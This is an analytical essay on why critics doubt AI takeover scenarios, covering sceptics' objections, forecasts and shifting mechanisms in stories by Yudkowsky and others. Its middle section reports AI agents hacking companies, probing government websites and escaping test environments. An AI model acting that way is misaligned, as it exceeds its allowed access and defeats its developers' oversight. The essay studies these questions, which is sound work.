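Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, looked at how people deliver the predictions without judging the predictions themselves. Researchers announce a sizeable chance of human extinction in calm, careful posts, while most people who believed this would be distraught. Wennerberg thought the researchers were sincere but could see why others doubt it. By contrast, the technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products look more powerful than they are.

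The table sorts some of these critics, and some earlier ones, by the kind of doubt they emphasised.

| Date | Critic | Kind of doubt | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | leplen | Physical means | Molecular machines are less likely than superhuman AI |
| 2019 | Garfinkel | Speed | One system may not make a massive jump in ability |
| 2023 | Smith | Capability, physical means | Chatbots have no plausible way to end humanity |
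| 2023 | titotal | Physical means, speed | Nanofactories are decades away, if possible at all |
| November 2025 | El Louadi | Capability, interests | Nobody has observed AI improving itself without limit |
| 2026 | Kaveh | Physical means, speed | Moving materials takes time |
| September 2026 | Marcus | Physical means, motive | Nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone |
| September 2026 | Franzen | Motive | A very intelligent AI would value humanity |
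| October 2026 | Ball | Interests | The industry has set the terms of debate |
| October 2026 | Steckler | Physical means, speed | Armies are hard to seize and slow to change |

Critics have questioned the physical means of takeover throughout, but they shifted from doubts about molecules to doubts about supply chains and armies after the writers changed their stories. *AI 2027* used robot factories where Yudkowsky had used proteins, so critics had little reason to discuss the chemistry of diamond.

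Suspicion of the speakers isn't new either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned in June 2023 whether worries about existential risk deserved serious attention. It adds that the media cover this kind of criticism widely, but scholars have rarely developed it rigorously. Garfinkel made a similar complaint about sceptics in 2019.

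The ten critics were picked from different years and aren't a representative sample, and nearly all of them appear only once. Marcus is a partial exception. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 and quoted that review a year later as still relevant, so his objection neither shrank nor moved. titotal went from criticising nanobots in 2023 to criticising a forecasting model in 2025, but only because people concerned about AI had published a new argument.

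Public opinion may have shifted more than the critics' views. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research chart, based on about 2,300 responses, in which 64% of people thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. A Bloomberg journalist said a year's worth of change in attitudes had happened in one week. Franzen adds that the firm is aligned with the Democratic Party and that a think tank has accused its AI polling of using leading questions. The chart is dated 9 September, one day after Coxon resigned, so it can't include much of the reaction to him. If opinion did shift that quickly, a better explanation of the mechanism didn't cause it, because nobody had offered one.

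### What did events settle?

Doubts about capability weakened most. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that nobody had seen AI improve itself in a sustained way in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed an intelligence explosion. The argument rested partly on yearly gains on a standard multiple-choice test, which had shrunk while spending rose. But gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%. Within a year, METR estimated that AI had sharply accelerated progress at Anthropic. El Louadi's strict claim about autonomous self-improvement may still hold, because people direct that research, but METR's estimate contradicts the broader suggestion that AI contributes little to its own development.

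In other events, AI systems acted outside their limits. Steckler refers to agents hacking companies, probing government websites and escaping the closed environments where developers test them. Ajeya Cotra investigated one such case, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which involved the AI company and a firm that hosts AI models.

These incidents show that software can leave the environment where its developers put it, which people used to doubt. The AI-box games were about whether an AI could persuade someone to let it out, but an agent that can break out of a test environment doesn't have to persuade anyone. The incidents also make it harder to say that AI will only do what its operators intend.

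Incidents in which AI agents broke into computers don't resolve the doubts about lasting motive or physical power. An agent may break into a computer to finish the task it was given, with no interest in ruling anybody, and none of these agents acquired a factory. Steckler credits some writers with foreseeing how early incidents might go, and understands why it's tempting to assume the rest of their story will follow. But a correct forecast about hacking is good evidence of a writer's judgement about software and much weaker evidence of their judgement about armies.

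Attacks in which people use AI as a tool also increased in the autumn of 2026. Because people choose the targets, these attacks are better evidence for Franzen's fear of misuse than for any takeover story. But they do show that AI can make a familiar kind of harm easier to cause without any new technology, as writers who gave up nanomachines had argued.

The forecasters' answers from 2023 give a rough idea of how much the incidents should matter to a sceptic. The sceptics gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, a developer would disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, which included unprompted hacking. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.20% if this happened and 0.12% if it didn't. A formal finding by METR that AI could spread and survive on its own would raise their estimate to 1%. A sceptic of this kind who took the 2026 incidents seriously might therefore become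 several times more worried and still think extinction by 2100 very unlikely.

### Fair scrutiny or rationalisation?

When a critic drops one objection and raises another, a writer may suspect that the critic will never be satisfied. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) comes close to treating doubt itself as a problem to be fixed. It draws parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for root causes, and suggests interventions that might reduce doubt among AI researchers. The parallel is weak for takeover stories because people who deny that the climate is warming reject a long record of measurements, and there is no such record of AI takeovers.

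Each side suspects the other's motives. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which gives them a motive to believe it. The superforecasters had much less to lose by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%. Wennerberg suspects that some people secretly enjoy the thought of an apocalypse. These claims could be true of particular people, but they don't help a reader decide whether robots could run a power station.

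Once a scenario writer has defended one step, a careful reader should move to the next weakest, but should also consider the whole story more likely than before. The sceptics in the 2023 project handled this fairly well, because they wrote down in advance what would change their estimates and by how much. Most public critics have never given an overall probability for the story, so nobody can tell whether theirs went up.

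Another comment on the institute's summary explained the length of the arguments without accusing anyone. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the record, while people who expect a break with it have to explain how the break would happen, which takes longer. Koçak and colleagues found a small difference in this direction, with pessimistic conclusions about AI resting on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. As someone replied to the comment, this explanation doesn't make long arguments any more reliable.

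A new objection can also be a reply to a new claim. Hubinger gave a number without describing a mechanism, so Ball asked why anyone should trust the person giving it. Objections about trust are the hardest to resolve, because a reader who has decided that the warnings are an industry story has little reason to look at the next METR report. Koçak and colleagues point out that evidence can narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts, but warn that these disagreements may harden into conflicts of identity and value.

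### Writers who change the mechanism and keep the conclusion

The same test applies to people who tell takeover stories. Over time, the mechanisms in their stories became more ordinary, but the AI still won. Yudkowsky's AI used mail-order proteins in 2008 and diamondoid bacteria in 2022. In 2025, he and Soares had an AI start an epidemic and take over through robots before it built molecular machines. Alexander first wrote about a hypnotic hum, and later about an AI that might be no better at politics than a lobbyist.

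That can be reasonable. In the earlier example, five independent routes to physical power, at 20% each, gave a 67% chance that at least one would work. If a chemist convinces a writer that one of the five is impossible, the chance falls to 59%. The writer should become a little less confident but can fairly keep the conclusion. With fifty such routes, losing one would make almost no difference.

But a writer who relies on this defence has to believe in the other routes before the first one fails. Yudkowsky can reasonably claim he did, since he wrote in 2008 that he might find a better way with more time to think. He also has to accept that if the failure of the diamondoid bacteria would hardly have lowered his confidence, then the bacteria never supported it much, and readers who found them convincing gave them too much weight.

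Writers also normally lead with their best example, so when experts find serious faults in it, readers should become more doubtful about the examples held back, unless those rest on different knowledge. The epidemic and the robots partly do, because they depend on biology and manufacturing instead of the chemistry of diamond. But like the bacteria, they require the AI to make something dangerous work at full scale without a full-scale test.

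Some people on the worried side have changed how worried they are overall, as well as the mechanisms they describe. Barak has become less worried about loss of control, based on the behaviour of current models, which others can check. Carlsmith became more worried but didn't say which premise had changed. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are confident only about how their story ends, so it's hard to know what criticism of any particular step would change their minds.
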